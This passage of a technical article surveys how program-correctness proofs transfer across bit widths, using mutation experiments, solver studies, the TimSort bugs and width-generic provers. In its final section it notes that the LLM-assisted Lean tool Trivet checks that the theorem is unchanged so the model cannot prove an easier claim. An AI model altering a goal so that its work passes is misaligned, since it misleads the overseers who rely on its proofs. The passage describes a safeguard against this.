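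The principle fails for programs that compare and move values in separate steps. For example, a program might sort three numbers correctly except when a < b < c, in which case it swaps the first two. It passes all eight tests with 0s and 1s, because none of them has three different values, but it fails on 1, 2, 3.

The djbsort tools use the 0-1 principle to verify compiled machine code. They first unroll the code for a given array length and rewrite it as a sequence of minimum and maximum operations. This step depends on the integer width. For example, the source code finds the minimum of two 64-bit integers with a subtraction, several bitwise operations and a shift by 63. An SMT solver can check the rewriting rules for various widths. Once only minimum and maximum operations remain, the rest of the proof holds for integers of any size.

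An array of 1,024 elements has 2^1024 possible inputs of 0s and 1s, so the tools split the program into steps that merge two sorted lists. Each merge needs only a few tests with larger numbers. For example, four tests are enough to verify a merge of three numbers with five. On a large server, the tools verified four implementations at every length from 0 to 1,024 in 71 minutes.

### Polynomials without branches

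A program that only adds, subtracts and multiplies computes a polynomial, so a finite number of tests can prove two such programs equal. Suppose the programs have k inputs, and neither polynomial raises any input to a power higher than d. If their exact results agree for every combination of integer inputs from 0 to d, they agree for all integers. This takes (d + 1)^k tests.

With one input, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. If two programs agree on d + 1 inputs, their difference has d + 1 roots, so it must be zero. With two inputs, x and y, we can write the difference as a polynomial in y whose coefficients depend on x. For each x in the grid, this polynomial has d + 1 roots, so all its coefficients are zero. Each coefficient is itself a polynomial in x with d + 1 roots, so it is zero for every x. Repeating this step extends the argument to any number of inputs.

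For example, nine tests with x and y from 0 to 2 prove that (x + y)² − (x − y)² equals 4xy for all integers. Fewer tests are not enough in general. A program that computes x(x − 1) returns 0 when x is 0 or 1, so a third test is needed to distinguish it from a program that always returns 0.

The tests must use exact arithmetic, because with wraparound a polynomial can be zero for every input without being the zero polynomial. For example, a program that multiplies the 10 consecutive integers from x to x + 9 returns 0 for every input at 8 bits, because the product is always a multiple of 10!, which is 256 · 14,175. In Python, the same program returns 3,628,800 for x = 1. With 130 consecutive integers, the same happens at 128 bits, since 130! is a multiple of 2^128. A solver could correctly prove that this longer program always returns 0 at 128 bits, but in Python it returns a nonzero value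 for every positive integer.

A wraparound proof does transfer to integers of any size if the two programs' exact results differ by less than 2^128 at every point of the grid, because results that close are equal whenever they agree modulo 2^128. In the example with 4xy, the results can differ by at most 20 on the nine grid points, so even a 5-bit wraparound proof would establish the equation for all integers.

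The grid can become too large to check. Each squaring doubles the degree, so 20 squarings give a degree of 1,048,576, and with three inputs the grid has about 10^18 points. Random tests are a good substitute. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most D agree on a random input with probability at most D/N, if each input is drawn from N values. For a degree of one million and 128-bit inputs, the chance that one exact test misses a difference is less than one in 10^32. This bound does not apply to the bit-counting program that fails for a single 256-bit input, because that program is not a polynomial over the integers.

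### Branches that depend on products

These guarantees disappear when a program can multiply its inputs and then branch on the result. Suppose a Python program takes non-negative integers x and y and returns 1 if y is positive and

x² − 1021y² = 1

It returns 0 otherwise. Is it equivalent to a program that always returns 0?

A wraparound check at 128 bits would find a false counterexample, x = 1 and y = 2^64. The square of y is 2^128, which wraps to 0, so the equation appears to hold. An exact encoding avoids this by using 267 bits for the intermediate results. With exact arithmetic, the two programs agree on all pairs of 128-bit inputs. But they are not equivalent, because the first program returns 1 for:

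- x = 198,723,867,690,977,573,219,668,252,231,077,415,636,351,801,801
- y = 6,219,237,759,214,762,827,187,409,503,019,432,615,976,684,540

This x has 158 bits and this y has 153. One line of Python can confirm the equation. To see that no smaller solution exists, we can compare 1021 with other values of D in the Pell equation, x² − Dy² = 1. Sequence *A033316* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists each D whose smallest solution is larger than that of any smaller D, and 1021 comes directly after 661. A notebook by filifa (2025) gives the smallest x for 661 as 16,421,658,242,965,910,275,055,840,472,270,471,049.

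The smallest x for 1021 must be larger than that. If it is s, the next one is 2s² − 1, which would have at least 75 digits. The x above has 48 digits, so it must be the smallest.

The size of the constant D is a poor guide to the size of the smallest solution. For D = 1020 the smallest x is 511, and for D = 1022 it is 1,023. OEIS's *A033313* shows the same pattern for smaller values of D, where the smallest x is 31 for D = 60, 1,766,319,049 for D = 61 and 63 for D = 62. Robertson (2004), in *Solving the generalized Pell equation x2 −Dy2 = N*, remarks that there is no easy relationship between D and the smallest solution.

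If the constant is 1024, the program always returns 0. Since 1024 is 32², the equation becomes (x − 32y)(x + 32y) = 1, which has no solution with a positive y. An exact 128-bit check therefore gives the same answer for 1021 and 1024, although only the 1024 program is equivalent to "return 0". For 661, the smallest x has 124 bits, so a complete 128-bit check would find that the program differs from "return 0".

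Mathematicians have a method that finds the smallest solution of any Pell equation, so they can settle these programs without a search. Matiyasevich's theorem implies that no such method exists for polynomial equations in general. As with wraparound arithmetic, no algorithm can therefore calculate a sufficient number of bits for every Python program that tests a polynomial equation and returns 1 if it holds.

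Each of these programs still has a cutoff for the claim that it always returns 0. If the program ever returns 1, the size of the smallest input that makes it return 1 is a cutoff. If it never returns 1, any size is a cutoff.

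## How often small scopes have been enough in experiments

When nobody can calculate a cutoff for a program, trust beyond the checked inputs depends on the small-scope hypothesis. Researchers have tested it in two main ways. Some planted errors in correct programs and measured how large an input has to be to expose them. Others reduced the bit widths in existing solver formulas and checked whether the answers changed. The planted-error experiments measure scope as a number of objects, so they are only indirect evidence about a 128-bit proof.

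### Planted errors in Java data structures

The first large test of the small-scope hypothesis was *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, a 2003 report by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues that expanded a 2002 draft. They took ten Java programs that implement data structures such as search trees, heaps and linked lists. A tool then produced 2,595 altered versions, called mutants, by making small changes that imitate typical slips, such as writing <= for <, using the wrong variable or calling the wrong method.

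Another tool, Korat, generated every valid input within a scope. For a search tree, scope 3 means at most three nodes, holding values from 1 to 3. There are 15 such trees. An input catches a mutant if the mutant gives a different result from the original program, damages the data structure, runs far too long or runs out of memory.

The table adds up the results for all ten programs.

| Scope | Mutants caught | Share of all mutants |
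|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707 | 27% |
| 2 | 1,457 | 56% |
| 3 | 2,113 | 81% |
| 4 | 2,331 | 90% |
| 5 | 2,423 | 93% |
| 7 (5 for three of the programs) | 2,461 | 95% |

The share of mutants caught at the same scope varied a good deal between programs. Tests on lists of up to three elements caught 243 of the 244 mutants of Java's linked list, but the same scope caught only 61% of the mutants of TreeMap, a balanced search tree in Java's library.

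One mutant of the search tree shows how a slightly larger input can matter. When the original program removes an item, it may run a loop that moves down the tree one node per step. The mutant computes every step from the starting node instead of the current one. This makes no difference if the loop runs once or not at all. The loop can run twice in a tree with five nodes, and then the mutant never stops. Trees with four nodes are enough to run every line of the removal code, so a tester who stopped at full line coverage would miss the error.

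The 134 mutants that survived are harder to interpret. Some are equivalent to the original program, so no input can catch them. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the survivors for the two programs with the lowest catch rates, both just under 90%. In the program they had written themselves, every mutant they inspected was equivalent. For the other, TreeMap, they could not always tell, so they also tried scope 8. All the survivors passed again, which they took as further evidence of equivalence. But this reasoning relies on the small-scope hypothesis, because a mutant that first fails at scope 9 would also pass at scope 8. In five of the ten programs, the last increase in scope still caught new mutants, 32 in total.

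Marinov and colleagues also compared exhaustive tests of small inputs with random samples of larger ones. For each program, they drew a random sample from the largest scope, with as many inputs as the entire next smaller scope. The sample caught fewer mutants than the smaller scope in five programs, the same number in three, and more in two. This modestly supports checking small cases completely, though the two scopes differed by only one step.

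### Planted errors in answer-set programs

Oetsch and colleagues applied the same design to answer-set programs in 2012. An answer-set program consists of rules that describe a valid solution, and a solver finds the solutions. A graph-colouring program, for instance, has rules that give each node exactly one colour and forbid neighbours from sharing a colour. The scope is the number of distinct constants in the input, such as node names and colours. Oetsch and colleagues took 20 programs from a solver competition and created up to 300 mutants of each, with changes such as deleting a rule or inserting a "not".

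For graph colouring, testing at scope 2 caught 22% of the mutants, scope 3 caught 43% and scope 4 caught 95%. For a program that finds knight's tours on a chessboard, scope 5 caught none and scope 6 caught 77%. A suitable scope was usually a little larger than the number of constants in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule. Programmers can calculate this figure from the code, as they can with some cutoffs, but it is an unproven rule of thumb.

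At the largest scope tested, the catch rate ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on the program. Oetsch and colleagues attribute the rest to equivalent mutants. When the catch rate stopped rising, they took this as a hint that only equivalent mutants were left, and then inspected at least a random sample of those by hand.

Their own figures show that this hint can mislead. For a program that solves Sokoban puzzles, the catch rate was 60% at scopes 4 and 5, 84% at scopes 6 and 7, and 94% at scope 8. Someone who stopped at scope 5 because it caught nothing new would have missed about 100 of the 295 mutants.

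A re-evaluation presented in 2024 and published in 2025 changed the test oracle, the means of judging whether an output is right. In 2012 the oracle was the original program, but testers rarely have a correct version to compare with. The re-evaluation ran several benchmarks against actual test oracles. Testing within small scopes still found a high proportion of errors, but the results varied between benchmarks and were reliable only with a suitable oracle.

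In a solver proof, the specification is the oracle. If the specification for an absolute-value function requires only that the result not be negative, an incorrect program that always returns 0 will pass at every width.

All these experiments assume that mutants resemble real errors, and the evidence for that is mixed. Tests written to catch mutants would have caught some real bugs. But catching mutants is only weakly linked to catching real bugs once the number of tests is taken into account, and many real bug fixes change more than one symbol. One of the ten Java programs, taken from a system for locating services on a network, provides some direct evidence, because exhaustive testing at small scopes had already found real bugs in its original version.

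Mutation also tends to produce errors that show up on many inputs, because it makes changes such as swapping an operator or a variable. It seldom creates an error that appears only when a number exceeds some large limit, and Korat's inputs could hardly have revealed one, since the trees held values no larger than 7. The changes also imitate human mistakes, which may differ from those AI systems make.

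### Reducing the width of solver formulas

The closest test of transfer between widths is the 2018 experiment by Jonáš and Strejček. They used formulas from the SMT-LIB benchmark collection that combine bit-vector arithmetic with "for every" and "there is", as in "for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0".

They made a version of each formula at every width from one bit up to its original width. To reduce a formula to w bits, they shortened all wider variables to w bits and kept only the lowest w bits of each constant. This produced 173,105 formulas. They then gave the solver CVC4 one minute per formula to decide whether it was satisfiable.

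The collection supplied 5,351 formulas. Jonáš and Strejček left out 21 with values wider than 100 bits, 111 that extract part of a bit-vector or join two together, and 314 for which CVC4 ran out of time at some width. That left 4,905.

The table shows how many of these formulas had a different answer at one or more of the reduced widths. The keymaera family of benchmarks supplied 3,970 of the formulas, and their answers changed unusually rarely, so the last column gives the share that changed among the other 935.

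| Reduced widths included | Formulas whose answer changed | Share of all 4,905 | Share outside keymaera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and above | 216 | 4.4% | 16.3% |
| 2 bits and above | 95 | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 4 bits and above | 32 | 0.65% | 2.1% |
| 8 bits and above | 14 | 0.29% | 1.1% |

Most of the formulas were originally 32 bits wide. For these, an 8-bit check nearly always gave the same answer as a 32-bit check, even outside the keymaera family. One-bit checks were much less reliable outside that family, where the answer changed at some reduced width for about one formula in six.

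### Why some answers changed

The cause of the change is known for 13 of the 14 formulas that changed at 8 bits or above. In nine of them, the cause is a constant that works only at some widths. Five of those nine contain the constant that ends in 22 binary zeros, which becomes 0 at 22 bits or fewer.

Three 64-bit formulas about shifts contain the condition x < 64, which ensures that a 64-bit value is never shifted by 64 or more places. At 32 bits, the same condition allows a shift by 40 places, which pushes out every bit. At six bits or fewer, the constant 64 becomes 0, and the condition is never true because no unsigned number is below 0.

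Another formula's answer changes when its width is reduced from 32 bits to 31. The formula requires a signed number x to be at most 2^30. At 32 bits this constant is positive, but at 31 bits its only 1 is in the sign bit, which makes it the lowest negative number. Only one value of x then meets the condition, whereas most values do at 32 bits.

The other four are the formulas with the product x · x, which have solutions only at odd widths. They require x · x divided by 2y, as signed numbers, to be at least 2^(w−2). At 5 bits, x = 4 and y = 15 meet this condition. The square is 16, which wraps to −16, and 2y is 30, which wraps to −2, so the quotient is 8, the required minimum. A quotient this large is possible only if the square equals the lowest negative number, and at even widths no square does.

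Someone who wants to reuse a proof at another width can look for these causes in the code, since fixed constants and products of variables are both easy to spot. When the formula has fixed constants, the result also depends on how it is converted. A programmer who moved the shift code to 32 bits would probably change 64 to 32, and the claim might then hold.

### What the width experiment leaves open

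If the answer had changed for all 446 omitted formulas, the share of changed answers would be 12% instead of 4.4%. The 314 timeouts are a particular concern because formulas that are hard to solve may also depend on width in more complicated ways. The experiment also provides no evidence about code that splits values into bytes or joins two halves together, since such code needs extraction or concatenation.

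The percentages also do not measure how often a narrow check would miss an error. A check misses an error when the formula has a solution, which is a counterexample, at the original width but not at the narrow one. Jonáš and Strejček counted these changes together with changes from unsatisfiable to satisfiable. Most of their formulas are unsatisfiable at the original width, including most of the 32 that changed at 4 bits or above. If those 32 were correctness checks, reducing the width would usually have caused a false alarm. A collection with few satisfiable formulas has few errors to miss, so it is a weak test of the claim that most errors show up in a small scope.

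Finally, the experiment only reduced widths. It can show how well results at 8 bits predict results at 32 bits, but no formula had an original width above 65 bits, and none was tested above its original width. Applying the finding to proofs at 128 bits and beyond therefore extrapolates past the widths tested. For example, the artificial eight-input program that returns 0 at every width up to 255 bits, but not at 256, would have counted as perfectly stable.

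### Using narrow widths without trusting them

In 2020, Jonáš and Strejček used their finding to build a faster solver, described in *Speeding Up Quantified Bit-Vector SMT Solvers by Bit-Width Reductions and Extensions*. It solves a formula at a narrow width first, then checks the solution at full width, so it does not depend on the narrow result carrying over.

One example is the claim that for every x and y there is a z such that x · (y + z) = 0. The solver Boolector needs several minutes for this at 32 bits but solves it instantly at 2 bits, where it finds the rule z = −y. The new solver extends this rule to 32 bits and checks it there, which is easy because y + (−y) is always 0. If the check fails, the solver doubles the reduced width and tries again, so a misleading result at a small width slows the solver down but cannot cause a wrong answer.

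Jonáš and Strejček ran this method alongside ordinary Boolector and took whichever answer came first. The reduced widths supplied the answer for 475 of 5,741 formulas:

| Reduced width | Formulas decided |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 193 |
| 2 bits | 141 |
| 4 bits | 111 |
| 8 bits | 23 |
| 16 bits | 7 |

Running the method in parallel with ordinary Boolector solved 5,485 formulas within five minutes each, 22 more than Boolector alone. Without ordinary Boolector, the method solved only 5,092, so it works best as a supplement.

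The method offers little help in proving a loop-free program correct. The claim "for every input, the program returns the specified result" has no "there is" part, so a narrow proof yields no rule to extend, and the check at full width is the same as the original problem. The method can still help find errors, because the solver can extend a narrow counterexample and test it at full width.

### Errors that need very large inputs

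Some real bugs appear only at sizes far larger than any tested in these experiments. A well-documented one was in TimSort, a sorting algorithm Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002 that Java and Android later adopted.

TimSort finds stretches of the array that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps a list of the lengths of the runs it has yet to merge. The merging rules are meant to keep each run in the list longer than the next two combined. Run lengths would then grow so quickly towards the start of the list that a few dozen runs would cover even a huge array, so Java reserved only a small, fixed amount of space for the list.

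However, the code checked only the last three runs. Suppose the list is 90, 60, 18, 16 and TimSort adds a run of 20. Since 18 is less than 16 + 20, the rule is broken, and the code merges 18 and 16 into a run of 34. The list is now 90, 60, 34, 20. Merging stops because 60 is more than 34 + 20, so the last three runs obey the rule. But the first three runs break it, because 90 is less than 60 + 34, and the code does not check them.

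The array still ends up correctly sorted unless so many short runs build up that the list of runs outgrows its space. OpenJDK's first report of the bug, *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, included a test program that crashed Java with an array of 65,536 elements. According to the report, this was very unlikely to happen by accident, but attackers might use it to crash a service.

Java's developers reserved more space, but this did not solve the problem. *Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python* (de Gouw and de Boer, 2015) describes how a failed attempt to prove TimSort correct revealed the broken rule. A second bug report, OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, includes a program that crashed the repaired version with 67,108,864 elements. The report proposed either checking the last four runs or making room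 for 49 runs instead of 40. De Gouw and de Boer proved that checking the last four runs restores the rule, and Python's developers adopted this solution.

Java's developers kept the old merging code and enlarged the list again, to 49. When a developer asked how they knew that was big enough, Priima (*8072909*, 2015) replied that the number came from the researchers' paper and that a test with 2,147,483,644 elements had passed. Three years later, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (*On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, 2018) found another error in Java's correction that could make sorting fail. One successful test near the maximum array size had not ruled it out, because a crash depends on the pattern of runs as well as the array's length.

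The midpoint error in binary search appears only with even larger arrays. Bloch remarks that a billion elements was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006, so users had outgrown the sizes at which the unchanged code worked. The fix Bloch first suggested for C and C++ was also faulty because it added two signed numbers before converting the result to unsigned, and the C standard does not define the result if that addition overflows.

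| Error | Array size in the failing case | Smaller check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| TimSort in Java, first report | 65,536 | the rule for run lengths, with five runs |
| TimSort in Java, after the first repair | 67,108,864 | the rule for run lengths, with five runs |
| Binary search with 32-bit integers | about 1.07 billion | five elements, with 4-bit integers |

These bugs do not show how common such errors are. They became well known partly because they survived for years, and errors with small counterexamples rarely last that long. Planted errors are probably biased the other way, because simple mistakes tend to cause failures on small inputs.

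Both programs contain a fixed limit that small inputs never reach. In TimSort it is the space for the list of runs, and in binary search it is the largest 32-bit integer. A smaller check can reveal the error if it lowers the limit along with the input, or if it tests the rule meant to keep the program within the limit. The bit-counting program that fails at 256 bits also has a limit, the largest value of a byte. Reducing the width of its input does not expose the error, because the bytes stay the same size. If it used 4-bit groups instead of bytes, the limit would be 15 and the same method would fail at 16 bits.

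## Proving a program correct at every width at once

A width-generic proof keeps the width w as a variable and establishes a claim for every value of w, so it needs neither the small-scope hypothesis nor a cutoff. Lean's automaton procedures already work this way for addition and bitwise operations. The methods below also accept products of variables, variable shifts or several widths. No algorithm can settle all claims of that kind, so these methods either give no answer for some claims or stop at a maximum width.

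Trying to prove a claim for every width can also show where it stops being true. For example, a proof of the loop-free bit count for every width w that is a multiple of 8 works only if w is at most 255. A failed proof attempt exposed the broken rule in TimSort in the same way.

### Making the width an integer

The 2019 method by Niemetz and colleagues translates bit-vectors into integers modulo 2^w, as int-blasting does, but leaves the width w as a variable. So 2^w is no longer a constant, and most SMT solvers don't support powers with a variable exponent.

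The translation therefore replaces 2^w with a function that the solver initially has no information about. It does the same for AND, OR and XOR, with the width as an extra input. It then adds axioms, which are statements about these functions that the solver may use in a proof.

Some axioms are complete definitions. The axioms for powers of two are 2^0 = 1 and 2^k = 2 × 2^(k−1). The axioms for AND split off the top bit and apply the definition again to the remaining k − 1 bits. Many proofs from these definitions need induction on the width, which is hard to automate. Other axioms are useful properties that Niemetz and colleagues picked by hand: a larger exponent gives a larger power, x AND x equals x, and 2^k − 1 is never even.

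A small example is the claim that x + x + 1 is never 0, whatever the width k. A proof takes three steps:

1. In integers, the claim is that (2x + 1) mod 2^k is not 0 when x lies between 0 and 2^k − 1.
2. If the remainder were 0, then 2x + 1 would be a multiple of 2^k. It is positive and smaller than 2 · 2^k, so it would have to equal 2^k itself.
3. Then 2^k − 1 would equal 2x, which is impossible because 2^k − 1 is never even.

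The proof covers every width from one bit upwards. A proof that uses only selected properties of the functions is as valid as one that uses their full definitions, because the real functions have those properties.

### Conditions once checked only up to 65 bits

Niemetz and colleagues first applied the method to invertibility conditions, which some solvers use to handle formulas containing "for every" or "there is". An invertibility condition is true exactly when an equation or inequality has a solution for x. For example, x AND s = t has a solution exactly when t AND s = t. If that condition holds, x = t is a solution. Conversely, if some x satisfies x AND s = t, then t has 1s only where s does, so t AND s = t.

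Earlier work had checked a set of these conditions at every width from 1 to 65 bits but had left open whether they could be proved for all widths. Niemetz and colleagues tried to prove 160 of them for all widths, using three solvers with a five-minute limit per attempt. They counted a condition as proved if at least one solver succeeded with at least one set of axioms.

| Axioms | Conditions fully proved |
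|---|---|
| Little more than the values of 2^0 to 2^3 | 40 |
| Full definitions | 64 |
| Selected properties | 76 |
| Definitions and properties together | 104 |
| Any of these | 110 |

For another 36 conditions, the solvers proved only that the condition is necessary for a solution or only that it is sufficient. For the last 14 they proved neither. Niemetz and colleagues reported no false condition, but their method was built to find proofs, and they left the search for counterexamples to future work. At least 110 of the 160 conditions therefore transfer from 65 bits to every width, and there is no reason in these results to think that the other 50 fail.

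A formula for x, such as x = t in the example above, makes it easier to prove that a condition is sufficient. Niemetz and colleagues had a solver generate such formulas at a width of 4 bits, and it found one for 143 of the 160 conditions. When they checked these formulas at widths up to 64 bits, 12 were wrong at some width.

Those 12 failures are a rare direct measurement of how often code that is correct at one width fails at another. A program generated short loop-free expressions, a checker accepted them for every 4-bit input, and about 8% failed at another width. The true share could be slightly higher, because some expressions might first fail above 64 bits. A check at 4 bits is much weaker than one at 128, so the figure doesn't apply directly to 128-bit proofs.

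The method did less well on compiler rewrites. Niemetz and colleagues started from 433 LLVM rewrites in the collection of Alive, the predecessor of Alive2. They set aside 113 that depended on a specific width and 140 that mixed widths or otherwise did not fit their translation. They proved 88 of the remaining 180. Most of these were bitwise operations and comparisons. One such rule replaces "a < 5 and a < 9" with "a < 5", and it works for any two constants in that order. This follows from the ordering of the integers and needs no facts about bits.

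The solvers proved none of the nine rewrites in the shift category, because these rewrites combine arithmetic with bitwise operations. When the claims were limited to widths of at most 64 bits, the solvers proved only rewrites they had already proved for all widths.

In a third test, the solver CVC4 generated pairs of expressions that are equivalent at 4 bits. The method proved that 94% of the pairs of true-or-false formulas are equivalent at every width, but it could prove this for only 935 (59%) of the 1,575 pairs of bit-vector expressions. That number was 878 before Niemetz and colleagues added each proved pair to the axioms and ran the solvers again. The remaining pairs may not be equivalent at some other width, or they may be equivalent at every width but too hard to prove.

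### Several widths and facts on demand

In practice, the 2019 method allows only one width per claim, which excludes any program that extends a number, truncates it or joins two numbers. *Bit-precise Reasoning with Parametric Bit-vectors* (Berger, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its language treats the width of x as an integer that can appear in the claim, so a user can write conditions such as "y is at least twice as wide as x".

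The solver also has to reject inconsistent combinations of widths. For example, x + (x joined to x) adds a k-bit number to a 2k-bit number, but both sides of an addition must have the same width. The translation therefore adds the condition k = 2k, which no positive width satisfies.

Operations that change the width have simple integer forms. Joining z to the left of a k-bit number v gives z · 2^k + v. Adding zeros at the top leaves the integer unchanged. Copying the sign bit into the new positions leaves the integer unchanged if that bit is 0, and otherwise adds 1s in all of those positions.

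When compilers handle conversions, they use the rule that if a program extends a number with zeros and then extends the result with copies of its sign bit, it could have used zeros both times. For example, the 3-bit number 101 becomes 0101 and then 0000101. Let x have w bits, and let the first step add n bits, where n is at least 1. The integer x is less than 2^w, so it's also less than 2^(w+n−1), the place value of the new top bit. That bit is therefore 0, and the second extension adds zeros. The proof holds for every combination of widths and needs only the fact that larger exponents give larger powers.

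Berger and colleagues also changed how the solver learns about powers of two and AND. Instead of starting with general axioms, it adds specific facts only when it needs them. The claim x AND x = x shows how this works:

1. The solver looks for a counterexample, with AND as an unknown function. It might choose a width of 3, x = 5 and x AND x = 0.
2. A comparison with the known properties shows that this is not how AND behaves. The solver adds the violated fact: if both inputs are the same number, AND returns that number.
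3. The solver searches again and finds that no counterexample is possible at any width.

If a proposed solution passes the comparison, it is a real counterexample with specific widths. A finished run is therefore correct whether it reports a proof or a counterexample, provided the software has no bugs. But a run may never finish, because there are infinitely many widths and the solver may keep excluding them one at a time without finding a fact that covers the rest.

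For the program that squares a w-bit number in m bits, it is easy to write in this language the condition that m is at least 2w, which a finite automaton cannot test. But proving the program correct also requires the fact that 2^w · 2^w equals 2^(2w), or something similar, and the seven kinds of facts about powers of two that Berger and colleagues list do not include it.

The choice of operations also affects which simplifications help. Before bit-blasting, replacing "AND two numbers, then extract some bits" with "extract the bits, then AND them" helps because it leaves fewer bits to process. Berger and colleagues use the reverse replacement because every extraction in integers requires a division, a remainder and powers of two, and the reverse needs only one extraction instead of two.

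They built the method into the solver cvc5 and report a significant improvement over the 2019 approach on varied benchmarks, including 200 conditions from Alive. The method could also replace the width-by-width checks that solver developers run on their own rules, such as the checks up to 256 bits for Bitwuzla.

### Rewriting two programs until they match

Chip designers face the same problem as compiler developers. Their design software replaces parts of a circuit with more efficient equivalents, and a single replacement rule may apply to numbers of many widths. *Parametric Bitwidth Rewrite Verification via Equality Saturation* (Rinaldi, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the rule that a + (b + c) equals (a + b) + c involves several widths if a circuit stores the intermediate sum in a different number of bits from the result.

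Suppose a, b and c have p bits, the intermediate sum has q bits and the result has r bits. With p = q = 2 and r = 3, the rule fails for a = 0, b = 3 and c = 1. Adding b and c first gives 4, which wraps to 0 in two bits, so the result is 0. Adding a and b first gives 3, and adding c then gives 4, which fits in three bits.

The rule is correct whenever q is at least r. Coward, in *Verifying EDA and compiler optimizations once and for all*, uses it to explain ParaBit, a solver for claims with several widths. The proof relies on one axiom: if the result of an addition has v bits, and one of the numbers being added was first cut to u bits, the cut makes no difference as long as u is at least v. This is true because the final result discards everything above v bits anyway. Applying the axiom to both sides removes q:

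- a + (b + c), with the inner sum cut to q bits, becomes a + (b + c) with an exact inner sum
- (a + b) + c, with the inner sum cut to q bits, becomes (a + b) + c with an exact inner sum

The two exact sums are equal, so the results are equal after both are cut to r bits.

With more complicated rules, it is hard to know which axiom to apply next, and a wrong choice can lead away from the proof. ParaBit avoids this choice with equality saturation. It stores expressions in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Applying an axiom adds a new expression to a group and keeps the old ones, so no step prevents another. If the two sides of the rule end up in the same group, the axioms that connected them form a proof.

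ParaBit has 99 axioms, and its developers verify each one separately. A false axiom could make it accept a false rule. A missing axiom can leave a true rule unproved, so a rule may still be correct even if ParaBit doesn't show that its two sides are equal.

The *Accepted Papers* list for CAV 2026, a conference on computer-aided verification, includes the ParaBit work as *A Multi-Width Parametric Equivalence Solver*, by Luigi Rinaldi, John Wickerson and Samuel Coward. Coward describes the earlier solver by Berger and colleagues as more general, but reports that ParaBit solves many more problems of this kind. One reason is that ParaBit records the width of each input to an operation. The earlier solver requires the inputs of an addition to have equal widths, so a rule with many widths needs many extra width extensions.

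### One solver call for 64 widths

*Toward A More Declarative InstCombine* (Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check many widths with an ordinary bit-vector solver. Such a solver accepts only fixed widths, so the method stores every number in a 65-bit vector and uses a mask to select how many of its bits count.

A smaller version uses 5-bit vectors. To represent a width of 3, the formula computes (1 << 3) − 1, which is 00111. ANDing any 5-bit number with this mask clears the upper two bits and leaves a 3-bit number. The mask also reproduces wraparound. At 3 bits, 7 + 1 should give 0. The 5-bit sum is 01000, and applying the mask gives 00000.

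In the full version, the width is another unknown in the formula, constrained to be at most 64. The solver searches for a counterexample over both widths and inputs. If it finds none, the rule is correct at every width from 1 to 64 bits.

This saves the most time when a rule has several widths. The conversion rule above involves the original width, the width after adding zeros and the final width. With 64 choices for each, there are 64³ = 262,144 combinations. According to Bhat and colleagues, Alive would need 18.5 hours to check them all, or about a quarter of a second each. The mask encoding covers them all in about one second.

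Part of that gain comes from unnecessary checks in the comparison. The first extension must add at least one bit and the second must not shorten the number, and only 43,680 of the combinations meet both conditions. Checking only those at the same speed would take about three hours, which is still about 11,000 times longer than one second.

However, the result is still a bounded proof. LLVM's *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine* (2026), the conference abstract for the talk, promises rules that are correct at all widths through finite-state reasoning, the approach behind the automaton procedures. But the encoding in the slides limits each width to 64, so a successful check does not by itself cover 65 bits. It extends to every width only if a theorem shows that checking widths up to 64 is enough.

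A user can raise the limit by using longer vectors. With 129-bit vectors, one successful check would cover 128 bits and every narrower width without relying on downward transfer. With 257-bit vectors, the check would also include the width at which the bit count fails. The added work depends on the operations. A multiplication that keeps only the lowest bits needs 2,145 partial products with 65-bit vectors and 33,153 with 257-bit vectors, even when the width being checked is narrow.

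Widths above 64 bits matter in practice. Slides published by LLVM (2025) mention Arm processors with vectors of up to 2,048 bits and the wide registers used for fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

The mask encoding is fast enough that an AI system can call it repeatedly while searching for general versions of existing rewrites. It does not yet support floating-point numbers or LLVM's overflow flags, such as "nuw".

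### Proofs written by a language model

Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, takes an old and a new piece of LLVM code and produces a Lean proof either that the new code refines the old or that it doesn't. The bit widths in the code can be variables. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplies the ideas for both kinds of proof, and Lean's kernel checks whether the result is valid.

An ordinary program first generates the theorem and a proof scaffold, which divides the theorem into cases. Nine kinds of operations and marks can cause undefined behaviour in the LLVM code that Trivet covers, and the scaffold makes a separate case for each one that occurs in the old code. Most of these cases follow directly from the definition of refinement. The model must fill the remaining gaps, or "holes", by proving that the old and new code return the same value whenever the old result is defined, and that the new code causes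 no undefined behaviour of its own.

One of Liao and colleagues' examples shows why the width matters. Let T be w · w, where w is the width in bits and the product wraps around at that width, so T is 64 at 8 bits. The old code computes y = (b + (T − 1)) + a and tests whether y < T. The two outer additions are marked "nuw", and the code assumes that y and T have the same sign when read as signed numbers. The new code tests whether a + b < 1, with that addition also marked "nuw".

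If T is at least 1, y is exactly a + b + T − 1 because nothing overflows. Then y < T exactly when a + b < 1. The sum a + b can't overflow either, since it is no larger than y, so both holes are filled.

The argument fails if T wraps around to 0, which happens at 2 bits (2 · 2 = 4) and at 4 bits (4 · 4 = 16). T − 1 then wraps to the largest number, and the additions avoid overflow only if a and b are both 0. But then y is the largest number, which is −1 when read as signed, and T is 0, so their signs differ, which violates the assumption. The old code therefore never has a defined result at these two widths, and almost any replacement would pass. A successful check of this rule at 4 bits would provide no evidence about 8 or 128 bits.

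Trivet accepts a proof only if it passes four checks:

- Lean's kernel accepts it.
- It contains no placeholders for missing steps.
- It uses only Lean's standard axioms.
- The theorem and the definitions of both programs are unchanged.

The last check prevents the model from proving an easier claim than the one it was given. The restriction on axioms also means that the proof depends on less software than a bv_decide proof, which relies on the Lean compiler.

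At the same time, Trivet asks the model for a counterexample with specific widths and inputs. The scaffold turns the suggestion into a complete proof, and Lean checks the proof by evaluating both programs. If the check fails, Trivet returns Lean's error messages to the model and asks for another suggestion, up to five in total.

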